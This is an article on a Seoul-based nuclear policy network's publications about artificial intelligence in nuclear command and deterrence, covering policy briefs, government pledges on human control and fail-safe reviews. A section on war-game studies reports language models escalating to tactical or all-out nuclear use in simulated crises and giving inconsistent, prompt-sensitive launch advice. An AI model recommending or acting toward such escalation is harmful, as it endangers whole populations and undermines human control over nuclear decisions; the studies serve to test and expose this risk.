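# The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risk

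## The network's founding, membership and first work on military technology, 2011 to 2024

The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament (APLN) is a Seoul-based association of former and serving politicians, diplomats, military officers and scholars who work to reduce nuclear dangers. Since 2025 it has published a growing number of papers on how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect nuclear deterrence and the decision to use nuclear weapons.

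In the Asia-Pacific, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States, which hold the two largest arsenals, keep forces in the Pacific. Japan, South Korea and Australia have no nuclear weapons of their own and rely on American ones for protection. APLN has had Chinese, Indian and Pakistani members since its founding, so its authors and signatories include people who have served or advised governments that could face each other in a nuclear crisis.

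### From Canberra to Seoul

Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996, announced the network in Canberra on 18 May 2011. According to the launch statement, APLN's *New Asia Pacific Leadership group to work for nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament* (2011), it brought together thirty former political, diplomatic and military leaders from thirteen countries. They aimed to get the public, and especially senior policymakers, to take nuclear threats seriously, and eventually to see nuclear weapons eliminated.

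The membership list that APLN attached to the statement includes six former prime ministers, among them Bob Hawke of Australia and Yasuo Fukuda of Japan. Nine of the thirty members came from nuclear-armed states, though none came from North Korea. Pakistan's three included Jehangir Karamat, a former chairman of its joint chiefs of staff, and India's two included Jaswant Singh, a former foreign minister. China's four were experts from research institutes, a university and the military academy, and the list mentions no ministerial posts for any of them.

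APLN's *Our History* names two inspirations for the network. One was the International Commission on Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament, which Evans had chaired with former Japanese foreign minister Yoriko Kawaguchi. Its 2010 report recommended new networks for research and advocacy. The other was the European Leadership Network, which former British defence minister Des Browne had convened earlier in 2011 for much the same purpose. APLN and the European network both started on grants from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that former US senator Sam Nunn and media owner Ted Turner then chaired. The Australian National University in Canberra housed APLN's first secretariat, under former UN official Ramesh Thakur.

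Seoul became the network's base only in 2019. By the start of 2018 the network had more than 90 members and wanted a full-time director and a professional office in Asia. It became a legal entity in South Korea, and from 15 September 2019 its Seoul staff ran it in full. Evans became chair, and Chung-in Moon, a South Korean scholar who was then a special adviser to his country's president, became the first full-time executive director. Shatabhisha Shetty, who had co-founded the European network and been its deputy director for over a decade, succeeded Moon in March 2021. Moon stayed on as vice-chair, and in September 2021 the former Indonesian foreign minister Marty Natalegawa succeeded Evans as chair. Membership rose to over 150 people from 22 countries in July 2024 and, according to APLN's *New Research Vertical* (2026), to over 170 from 24 countries by January 2026.

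Two American foundations have supplied much of the money since the move. The MacArthur Foundation's *Asia Pacific Leadership Network* lists grants for the network's general capacity of $1,050,000 over three years from 2020 and $250,000 over two years from 2022. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network* lists $200,000 for 2022 and $400,000 for 2023, and in March 2025 Carnegie approved another $500,000 over 24 months. Carnegie's grants were for talks between Asian and American experts. Neither foundation's grant descriptions mention AI. Germany's Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung paid for a volume on the South China Sea that came out in January 2026. South Korea's unification and foreign ministries have supported events and projects, which is relevant to how readers judge APLN's publications on the Korean Peninsula.

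### How the network speaks

APLN publishes in several forms, which represent different people's views. Group statements represent only the people who sign them. Members drafted APLN's *Inaugural Statement* (2011) at their first meeting in Tokyo and released it in Seoul that December with 31 signatories. The *Inaugural Statement* established that such texts represent "the views of those signing them". The same rule applies to the appeals that members have since made jointly with other networks.

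APLN's policy briefs and special reports carry a disclaimer that the opinions in them do not necessarily reflect the position of APLN or any of its members. This applies even to authors who hold posts in the network. For example, Manpreet Sethi, whom APLN's *Staff* page lists as a senior research adviser, wrote the brief that opened a research programme on disruptive technologies in January 2026.

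The network also runs Track II dialogues, which are talks on security between experts and former officials who do not formally represent their governments. The Carnegie grants pay for a series of these among participants from the United States, China and the wider region, and APLN passes the resulting recommendations to officials. A weekly newsletter summarises new papers and points readers to columns that members have written elsewhere. The issue of 23 January 2026, for example, pointed to an article by Natalegawa in *The Business Times*. Including a column in the newsletter does not make it the network's policy. APLN speaks in its own name mostly in announcements and project descriptions, so it is usually an overstatement to write "APLN argues".

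### The nuclear vocabulary

Almost everything the network has published on AI relies on a few terms from nuclear strategy. The first is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. In *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, Umi Ariga (2026) of the Japan Institute of International Affairs describes how part of such a system would work. If someone launched a missile over the Korean Peninsula, sensors on the ground and in space would probably detect it, automated processing would merge their readings, and data links and command networks would carry the result to a human decision-maker. Each layer speeds up the warning but also gives an attacker one more thing to disrupt.

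The chain can also fail without an attacker. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had fired five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with more missiles. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had set off the sensors.

Decision support is the use of AI to gather, sort or interpret information for people who then decide. Human control is the principle that people, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons; a "human in the loop" must approve the action before it happens. Decision support can weaken human control even when both are formally in place, because an officer who sees only a finished assessment has less information with which to question it than Petrov had. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of nuclear threats, distinguishes automation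 of the launch decision from automation in early warning and targeting. It reports some evidence, including from policymakers, that an automated launch system could make a nuclear threat more credible or more effective. It also finds drawbacks, such as heightened threat perceptions and, in some cases, greater fear of accidental escalation. Still, a government might see an advantage in giving up human control, so the principle cannot be taken for granted.

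Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that has it can wait out a doubtful warning, while one that fears losing its weapons on the ground has a reason to fire early. Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new weapons. The first of these conditions is called crisis stability. Petersson Ivre (2025) points out in *Strategic Stability and Nuclear Salience*, a paper for APLN, that some writers use "strategic stability" only for the prevention of nuclear first strikes, while others include conventional weapons and new technologies. Petersson Ivre adds that discussions of stability have paid comparatively little attention to allies without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and South Korea.

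Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or command links, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and non-nuclear brigades, which suggests that the two may share command and communication facilities (Acton 2018). If they do, an enemy that bombed those facilities to stop conventional missiles would also damage China's nuclear command, and Beijing might mistake the raid for the start of a nuclear first strike.

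### Favaro's ranking of technologies, 2021

The network's early agenda barely covered new military technology. Its inaugural statement in 2011 set out three subjects for work: deterrence, transparency about arsenals, and the nuclear fuel cycle. The statement's account of nuclear danger mentioned technology only in a phrase about "potentially destabilizing new cyber technology", and it did not mention AI.

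The oldest item on APLN's *Emerging Tech* page is *Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Stability*, a July 2021 article by Marina Favaro, a consultant at King's College London. The article condenses a longer King's College study, and a disclaimer states that the views are Favaro's. It examines which new technologies are most likely to escalate an existing crisis to nuclear use. Favaro argued that policymakers either lump all such technologies together or generalize from one famous case.

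The full study, *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (Favaro 2021), explains the method, which adapts a scoring procedure that the RAND Corporation first developed for transport planning. Favaro used a literature review, interviews and a workshop to cut a long list of candidate technologies to ten. Experts from several disciplines then answered fourteen questions about each. Some questions concerned effects on a crisis, such as whether the technology would help a state carry out a disarming first strike or spread false information. Others concerned budgetary, legal, ethical and technical obstacles to its adoption. Favaro then used a machine-learning method to group technologies with similar scores into four clusters.

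| Cluster | Technologies | Expected effect in a crisis | Favaro's main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort | Deep fakes; satellite jamming and spoofing | Corrupts or interrupts information | Detection, legislation and education; protection of early-warning satellites |
| Compress | Anti-satellite weapons; AI-powered cyber operations; hypersonic missiles; close-approach operations in space; swarm robotics | Shortens the time for decisions | Arms control; a pledge not to use strategic cyber weapons first |
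| Thwart | Directed energy weapons, such as lasers | Blunts a nuclear attack, which may weaken the other side's second strike | Limits on numbers and on placement in space |
| Illuminate | AI for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; small satellites for the same tasks | Gives leaders fuller and more accurate information | A promise by nuclear-weapon states not to target each other's NC3 |

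The experts worried most about the first cluster because they judged its technologies both harmful and easy to introduce. Two of the ten entries have AI in their names, and they are in different clusters. AI-powered cyber operations are grouped with technologies that put leaders under time pressure, while AI for surveillance is in the only cluster that Favaro presents as an opportunity to make crises safer. A third entry, deep fakes, also relies on machine learning. There is no separate entry for AI used in the nuclear command chain to advise on an alarm or a launch.

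The finding most open to challenge, particularly for Asia, is that AI surveillance is among the helpful technologies. Better surveillance can calm a leader who would otherwise have to guess what the enemy is doing, but it can also find the mobile launchers the enemy needs for a second strike. To a state with a small arsenal, that risk may matter more than the reassurance. The study's design made it hard to see this from the weaker side's perspective. Favaro used an imagined crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear-armed state as the test case and scored feasibility only for the United Kingdom, leaving aside how easily an adversary could adopt or counter the same technology. The report acknowledges these limits, and also that experts may overrate a technology because it is widely discussed.

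Favaro's wider remedies include confidence-building measures among the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). This remedy also suits the Asia-Pacific poorly, because it leaves out India, Pakistan and North Korea.

### Zala on entanglement, 2024

In 2021 the network began working with the Nautilus Institute and a nuclear-abolition research centre at Nagasaki University on how a nuclear war might start in Northeast Asia. The project team wrote thirty hypothetical cases of nuclear use, set between 2025 and 2030, and modelled the casualties in five (Shetty, 2024, *Introduction*). Many of the cases began with one side misreading the other's actions or intentions, often because the two were barely communicating.

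Benjamin Zala, a scholar of international relations, wrote one of the expert papers for the project's last year. In *Ben Zala reports on Northeast Asia's entanglement crisis*, Zala (2024) attributes the danger to alliances. American allies without nuclear weapons are buying conventional arms that can affect the nuclear balance when combined with US forces. For example, if South Korean missiles could destroy North Korean launchers while American sensors found the targets and allied interceptors stopped any surviving missiles, Pyongyang's ability to retaliate would be in doubt before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Zala argues that this entanglement is already driving a new nuclear arms race. In an earlier paper for the Nagasaki centre, the political scientist Bowers (2022) also saw conventional threats to nuclear forces as the gravest danger to stability in East Asia, because they push states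 to seek more secure second-strike forces.

Zala proposes "crisis management interoperability", in which allies that train to fight together would also prepare to manage crises together, so that the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces within an alliance did not confuse the signals it sent. He also wants governments to put as much effort into assurances as into threats, since an adversary that expects an attack whatever it does has little reason to hold back.

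The Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, argues in an issue brief that entanglement does not pose a significant risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation and that the usual reasons for expecting it are logically inconsistent. The disagreement is about what leaders would infer while conventional weapons were hitting their dual-use bases, and there has been too little fighting between nuclear-armed states to settle it. The thirty cases cannot settle it either. Experts wrote them, so the frequency of misreading in them reflects what experts find plausible rather than how often it would happen. Zala's argument still holds as a warning about a possible route to nuclear use, and his proposal for better crisis signalling would have little downside even if the Atlantic Council were right.

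Zala's abstract does not mention AI, nor do the summaries of the paper by Shetty and in APLN's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Weapon Use in Northeast Asia* (2024). However, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), an analysis of autonomous systems and AI, had already suggested that fast, coordinated swarms of autonomous weapons could widen conventional imbalances in Europe or Asia, and that a nuclear-armed state on the losing side might then be more willing to escalate.

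Others had studied AI and nuclear risk well before APLN did. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a volume on East Asian views of the subject, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), with contributors from China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. APLN's technology page lists only one item about AI and nuclear decisions between Zala's report and the network's first policy brief on the matter, in May 2025. It is a newspaper comment in which APLN member Tong Zhao discussed China's decision not to sign an international declaration that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

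## How AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence: two policy briefs, May 2025 and January 2026

Patil and Rawat (2025), analysts at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, wrote APLN's first policy brief on AI and nuclear decisions. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks* examines what could go wrong when states build AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Eight months later, Sethi (2026) took a wider view in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, examining how AI anywhere in a country's forces might alarm its nuclear rivals. All three authors work at Indian institutes and speak for themselves, not for the network.

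### Patil and Rawat: AI inside the command system

Patil and Rawat acknowledge that AI could help prevent an accidental launch by improving early warning and reducing false alarms and human bias. Software can sift reports from many sensors much faster than people can, which matters most in a crisis.

They write that most nuclear-armed states, including the P5, have begun to integrate AI into NC3, though they concede that details are sparse. Jack Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, disagrees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he finds no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into NC3, but considers it all but certain that AI will spread through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence,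 and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), specialists at a Washington workshop thought AI was already used in early warning and signal processing, but they counted older software that follows rules written by programmers as AI.

Patil and Rawat distinguish automation from autonomy. An automatic system reacts to a trigger in a preset way, as missile-defence interceptors have done for decades. Their nuclear example is the Soviet "Dead Hand", a semi-automatic retaliation system that the Soviet Union would have activated only if attacked. They describe AI systems as more "proactive" because these sort information and offer a first conclusion about what it means, which can erode human judgement. But the danger depends at least as much on how much authority a system has as on how it works. Dead Hand, their example of automation without AI, left less of the decision to humans than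 a program that summarises intelligence for a general.

Patil and Rawat's rule for nuclear forces is "suggestion, not action". AI may advise, but people must decide, because they can weigh the wider context and because leaders have learned restraint from decades of crises. Patil and Rawat would not apply this rule to conventional war, where a force could lose the initiative while waiting for human approval. That exemption is hard to reconcile with their concern about entanglement, since a fast autonomous strike on a base that houses both nuclear and conventional missiles could start a nuclear crisis.

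To show that governments already accept human control, they write that the 2020 NPT Review Conference endorsed it. Their footnote cites a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in 2022. Shanahan and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) both record the submission, and Shanahan adds that the working paper does not mention AI. The cited passage is therefore a pledge by three governments and does not show that the treaty's other parties agreed.

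Patil and Rawat describe three routes to escalation:

- **Entanglement.** A state whose NC3 comes under conventional or cyber attack may not know whether a nuclear strike will follow, and may retaliate before it finds out. An NC3 system dominated by AI might favour a large nuclear response.
- **Technical failure.** A cyberattack could cause a malfunction that ends in an accidental launch. A system could also meet circumstances for which nobody had trained it, while officers struggled to choose a response to an attack that had done no physical damage.
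- **Disinformation.** Deepfakes could make an invented threat look real and undermine trust in official denials.

"Suggestion, not action" would block the most alarming versions of the first two routes, because software that only makes suggestions cannot launch anything. It would not stop deepfakes, which can mislead a leader even if the command system contains no AI.

They also list four weaknesses of the technology. AI can "hallucinate", producing confident but false conclusions. Its reasoning is opaque, so users cannot check how it reached a result. Attackers can corrupt its data or processes without any early sign. In a 2026 survey, APLN members ranked cyber threats above AI itself. AI's reasoning may also differ from human thinking, so that it escalates where people would hold back.

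Patil and Rawat expect India not to automate NC3 in the short to medium term, citing its political and military priorities, limited resources and young defence AI sector. But India is already combining precision weapons, satellite targeting and airborne sensors in ways that mix nuclear and conventional capabilities, so it could face the entanglement problem long before it automates any part of its nuclear command.

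Patil and Rawat recommend that each government first classify the threats to AI in NC3 and plan for how people and software would perform in normal conditions and under attack. Governments should then use the results to develop common standards, including human approval and protection against cyberattack. Patil and Rawat want fail-safe measures to become a norm among nuclear-armed states, comparable to a no-first-use policy or a moratorium on testing. They also call for dialogue, ethical guidelines and simulations. They do not specify which uses of AI a government should refuse, and Sethi's brief is more definite about this.

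### Sethi: four sources of fear

Sethi begins by observing that a human decision is less independent when AI has gathered and interpreted the information behind it. Deterrence also depends on mutual vulnerability, so any technology that seems to let one side strike without suffering retaliation can destabilise a crisis.

Sethi's first concern is the survival of second-strike forces. AI can quickly combine data from many sensors, recognise patterns and match targets to weapons. It might expose mobile missiles on land and perhaps even submarines in deep water. A state that fears this may keep its weapons on high alert or build new ones that are harder to stop. Her example is Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. Sethi treats AI surveillance mainly as a threat to the side under observation, whereas Favaro's 2021 study counted it among the technologies that could calm a crisis.

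Sethi's second concern is NC3 itself. She warns that "AI advances in quantum computing" could break the encryption on nuclear communications and let an intruder intercept or disrupt them. This confuses two technologies, because a quantum computer's threat to encryption does not depend on AI. A more direct link between AI and encryption appeared in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer American post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they are restricting access to the research. The announcement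 makes Sethi's general worry about AI and encryption more plausible, though for a different reason from hers, but it concerned internet cryptography and is not evidence about any state's NC3.

Sethi also writes that faster analysis could give leaders longer to think, but could also speed up the fighting and press them to decide sooner. She contrasts this with the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy chose a naval blockade partly because it gave both sides time for a political solution. Su and colleagues report that in May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and that one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That estimate comes from one side in the conflict. The time was short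 partly because the missile was fast and the distance small, so AI guidance was at most part of the problem.

Sethi's last concern is how states perceive their rivals' AI and their own. A state that believes its rival has pulled ahead in AI may adopt a riskier nuclear posture, while a state that overrates its own systems may be too ready to use them. She quotes the suggestion in a 2018 RAND report that AI might work "just well enough to feed uncertainty". Fear of a rival's AI could do damage even if the technology failed, and the rival could hardly dispel that fear without revealing what its systems can do.

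### Could an attacker be sure?

Sethi argues, however, that no attacker can be certain of destroying all of an opponent's weapons. The basis of deterrence remains as long as some retaliation is possible, and a state that trusts AI to deliver a perfect first strike may be badly miscalculating.

A simple calculation, which does not come from Sethi or APLN, illustrates how much reassurance this offers. Suppose an attacker destroys each launcher with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* launchers survives is then *p*ⁿ.

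| Assumption | No survivors among 100 launchers | No survivors among 20 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Each destroyed independently, *p* = 0.9 | about 0.003% | about 12% |
| Each destroyed independently, *p* = 0.99 | about 37% | about 82% |
| 5% chance that a shared weakness dooms all; otherwise independent, *p* = 0.9 | about 5% | about 17% |

Small arsenals are more vulnerable, but even against 20 launchers, an attacker with a 99% success rate for each shot runs a risk of almost one in five that at least one launcher survives to retaliate. The attacker also cannot measure its success rate before a war. If it believes the rate is 99% and the true rate is 90%, its chance of destroying all 20 launchers is 12%, not the 82% it expects.

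Sethi's counterweight restrains the stronger side more than it reassures the weaker one. An 18% chance of keeping a single launcher may deter a cautious attacker, but it also gives the defender a strong reason to disperse its weapons early or fire on warning.

Independence is also a generous assumption. If all the launchers use the same hiding method or communications link, one AI-assisted discovery could expose them together. The table's last row shows that even a 5% chance of such a discovery removes most of the protection that the larger force gained from its numbers. In the extreme case, where the launchers either all survive or are all destroyed, the chance of total loss is *p*, whether there are 20 launchers or 100. Shared errors can also hurt the attacker. If its software mistakes one type of decoy for a launcher everywhere, much of the arsenal could survive. In the all-or-nothing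 case with *p* = 0.9, the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of facing the entire force.

Sethi proposes seven measures:

1. Physically separate the launch command from the systems for decision support and early warning.
2. Use AI only for decision support, and possibly forbid it to generate policy options.
3. Prohibit autonomous weapons for nuclear delivery.
4. Give people more scope to intervene and slow the process at every stage.
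5. Ban AI applications that can maliciously manipulate data in NC3.
6. Prohibit cyberattacks on NC3 and crisis communications.
7. Maintain secure and trusted channels for communication in a crisis.

She concedes that such commitments cannot be verified, but argues that states would benefit from them even if they acted alone. Her argument is most convincing for the first, second and fourth measures, which protect a state from its own mistakes whatever its rivals do. A promise not to attack NC3 helps only if the other side believes it. The seventh measure, a hotline, is an exception to her concession, since both sides can test whether it works. The third would require Russia to give up Poseidon, at least as Sethi describes it, and she does not explain why Moscow would agree.

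### Language models in war games

Patil and Rawat write that AI has an "inherent tendency to favour escalation". Their source is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested five language models from 2023. In each game, one model played all eight countries for fourteen simulated days, choosing each country's actions from a list of 27 that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three opening situations (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack).

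No model significantly reduced tensions over the course of a game, and some runs escalated abruptly. But nuclear actions were rare among the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. Nuclear actions made up about 0.2% or less of the total for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, compared with about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training. A difference this large suggests that escalation depends heavily on how developers train a model, which counts against calling it "inherent". Rivera and colleagues call their results an illustrative proof of concept.

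In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, whom Patil and Rawat quote as optimists about military autonomy, repeated part of the experiment with one small model. They cut the average escalation score by 48% by making the model's output less random. Instructing the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their evidence shows that users can influence escalation, but they tested only one model in one calm scenario, which is a narrow basis for policy.

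Newer models in a harsher game behaved very differently. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers through 21 crises. Each turn, the models announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a random "accident" built into the simulation escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

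Payne's results are directly relevant to Sethi's concern about time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario.

The wording and language of a prompt can also affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models recommended launching in most runs, whatever the language. Touchent presented the task as a board game in which launching was always the winning move, so the high rates are weak evidence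 of what the models would advise in a real crisis. The language effect still matters in Asia, where governments may use these systems in languages in which nobody has tested them for restraint.

The largest of these experiments found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. The models chose either nuclear threats or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 20% when advising Pakistan, compared with 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, because states have different doctrines and Pakistan, for example, does threaten early use.

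The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. An official who consulted such a system once might get advice that it would contradict if asked again. This inconsistency is a stronger objection to relying on the models than any single rate of nuclear use, because those rates depend so much on the design of the game. Payne's models fought long contests with a winner and a loser, while those in the benchmark answered isolated multiple-choice questions. Neither study compared the models with people in the same scenarios. League and Dawson (2026), who ran an AI war game between two nuclear-armed neighbours with a border dispute, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of the escalation is still unknown.

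### False outputs and the people who must catch them

"Hallucination" also looks less uniform than Patil and Rawat suggest. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Developers can evidently build models that guess far less, but some of the most capable ones still guess often. The test puts factual questions to language models, so it does not measure how often software that reads radar or satellite data would report a missile that was not there.

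"Suggestion, not action" relies on people to notice such errors. Both Shanahan and Su et al. warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which stress and time pressure could worsen. Evidence on military users is limited. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Army cadets with similar members of the public on a simulated target-identification task, in which an algorithm or a human analyst gave advice. It found some evidence that the cadets judged the benefits and risks of AI better. That is encouraging for training, but questioning a missile warning with only minutes to decide is far harder than identifying a target in an experiment.

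### The case for AI as a safeguard

Nuclear deterrence already depends on fallible people and sensors. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, software that checked the satellite report against other sensors and the position of the sun might have exposed the mistake at once. Su and colleagues note that faster detection could give leaders more time to respond. Shanahan adds that AI could help verify arms-control agreements and make warheads safer and more secure. If leaders had better grounds to believe that no attack was under way, they would have less reason to fire early, which would strengthen crisis stability.

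This case is strongest for tasks that people can check without time pressure. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop saw little risk in using AI for maintenance, and some thought it could correct human bias. They were more worried about its use in planning, targeting and advice on decisions. There have been so few nuclear crises that developers have little data to train or test a system for one. Governments can also gain time without AI, for example by changing their doctrine, and the participants wanted them to compare such alternatives first. If a missile can arrive in less than a minute, as the Pakistani official described in 2025, even perfect software would leave a leader almost no time to deliberate. Keeping conventional strikes away from nuclear command centres would help more than improving the software.

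## Joint appeals for fail-safe reviews and human control, 2021 to 2026

APLN's members also appeal to governments jointly, usually with partner organisations in Europe and the United States. AI was a late addition to these appeals. In 2021 APLN, the European Leadership Network, The Elders (a group of former statesmen and stateswomen) and the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group asked the P5 to affirm together that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The text, which the Munich Security Conference published as *Leadership groups call on P5 to jointly reaffirm*, does not mention AI and refers to technology only once, in a remark that new technologies leave leaders less time to decide.

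The P5 made the declaration in January 2022. The appeal may have helped, but three of the five leaders had already accepted the same sentence. Presidents Biden and Putin affirmed it in June 2021, and Putin and Xi did so twelve days later.

*Protecting nuclear arms control is a global imperative*, a joint statement by APLN and the European network in May 2023, had over 250 signatories from 50 countries. They asked Russia and the United States to respect the limits in New START, their last nuclear arms treaty, and to negotiate a successor before it expired in February 2026. The treaty expired without a successor. The statement does not mention AI, although APLN's authors draw on the European network's research on AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

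### What governments have promised

By then some governments had begun to promise human control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their wording:

| Text | Governments | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper for the NPT Review Conference, August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use |
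| "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsers include the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan | The same |
| Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| National reports to the NPT Review Conference, 2026 | United States | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
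| | Russia | Human judgement is to play a "decisive role" in the nuclear field |

None of these texts is a treaty, and none provides a way to check compliance. The Seoul text is voluntary, and China did not endorse it. Biden and Xi affirmed a "need" but agreed on no steps that either country would take to meet it. Congress went slightly further in a defence act for fiscal year 2025, although the act binds only the United States. Under the act, it is American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

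Under the Biden–Xi formula, software could detect a missile, judge it to be nuclear and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision to launch. The 2022 formula also covers the actions that inform the decision, so it would require some human involvement in the earlier stages. It is unclear how much, since governments have not agreed on any definitions.

They have also resisted others' attempts to regulate AI in nuclear command. Hassan Elbahtimy, a scholar of nuclear policy, notes in *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference* that the UN adopted a resolution on the risks over the opposition of France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three of those four had written the 2022 working paper.

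### How a fail-safe review works

APLN's joint work has concentrated on the fail-safe review, in which a state checks its own safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. In *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which promotes such reviews, says a review could cover nuclear policy and force posture, operating procedures, command systems, and the design of weapons and delivery vehicles. Possible remedies include a no-first-use policy, personnel screening, mechanisms to destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, and changes that give leaders more time.

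The reviewers could be retired scientists, officers and defence officials. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) adds two rules drawn from American experience. Reviewers should not currently hold operational posts in the nuclear forces, and people who disclose a weakness should be confident that nobody will punish them and that the information will stay secret.

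A review needs no treaty or verification because, like several of the measures that Sethi proposed, it protects a state from its own mistakes whatever its rivals do. But the secrecy that allows officers to speak freely also keeps outsiders from confirming how thorough the reviewers were, what they found and whether the government acted on it.

The United States has conducted two fail-safe reviews. The first ran from 1990 to 1992. The government has declassified part of it, but most of its recommendations remain secret, and carrying them out took several years and two administrations. The second, from 2022 to 2024, examined threats from AI among other topics. The Biden administration released none of it, reasoning that publication might discourage other states from starting their own reviews by making them think they would have to publish too. In its summary, NTI calls the continued secrecy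 partly a missed opportunity. It also suggests that the AI analysis may need updating after two years of rapid development, and that a "modular" review of that part alone could be enough.

### Dialogues with China and Pakistan

APLN, NTI and the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, brought together American and Chinese experts and former officials, along with some serving Chinese officials, in Beijing from 11 to 13 October 2024. NTI reports that the participants considered fail-safe reviews valuable for every nuclear-armed state, but that "fail-safe" was hard to translate. They discussed four Chinese definitions, including one that meant preventing a loss of control over nuclear weapons and another that meant managing the consequences of nuclear weapons accidents. A government could endorse "fail-safe" in the latter sense without committing to prevention. The Chinese version of the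 2026 joint statement instead used a literal translation, roughly "malfunction safety", with the English word beside it.

The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 11 and 12 October 2025. According to APLN's *Pathways to Facilitate Global Fail-Safe* (2025), former senator Sam Nunn and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz led the American side, and NTI paid for the project. On 13 October the APLN and NTI delegation met senior officials at China's foreign ministry and the Communist Party's international department. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) lists AI, cyber and space systems as possible weaknesses for the two sides to discuss. The organisers agreed to keep promoting a review in China, to seek a P5 statement on fail-safe and to plan a third dialogue for about October 2026.

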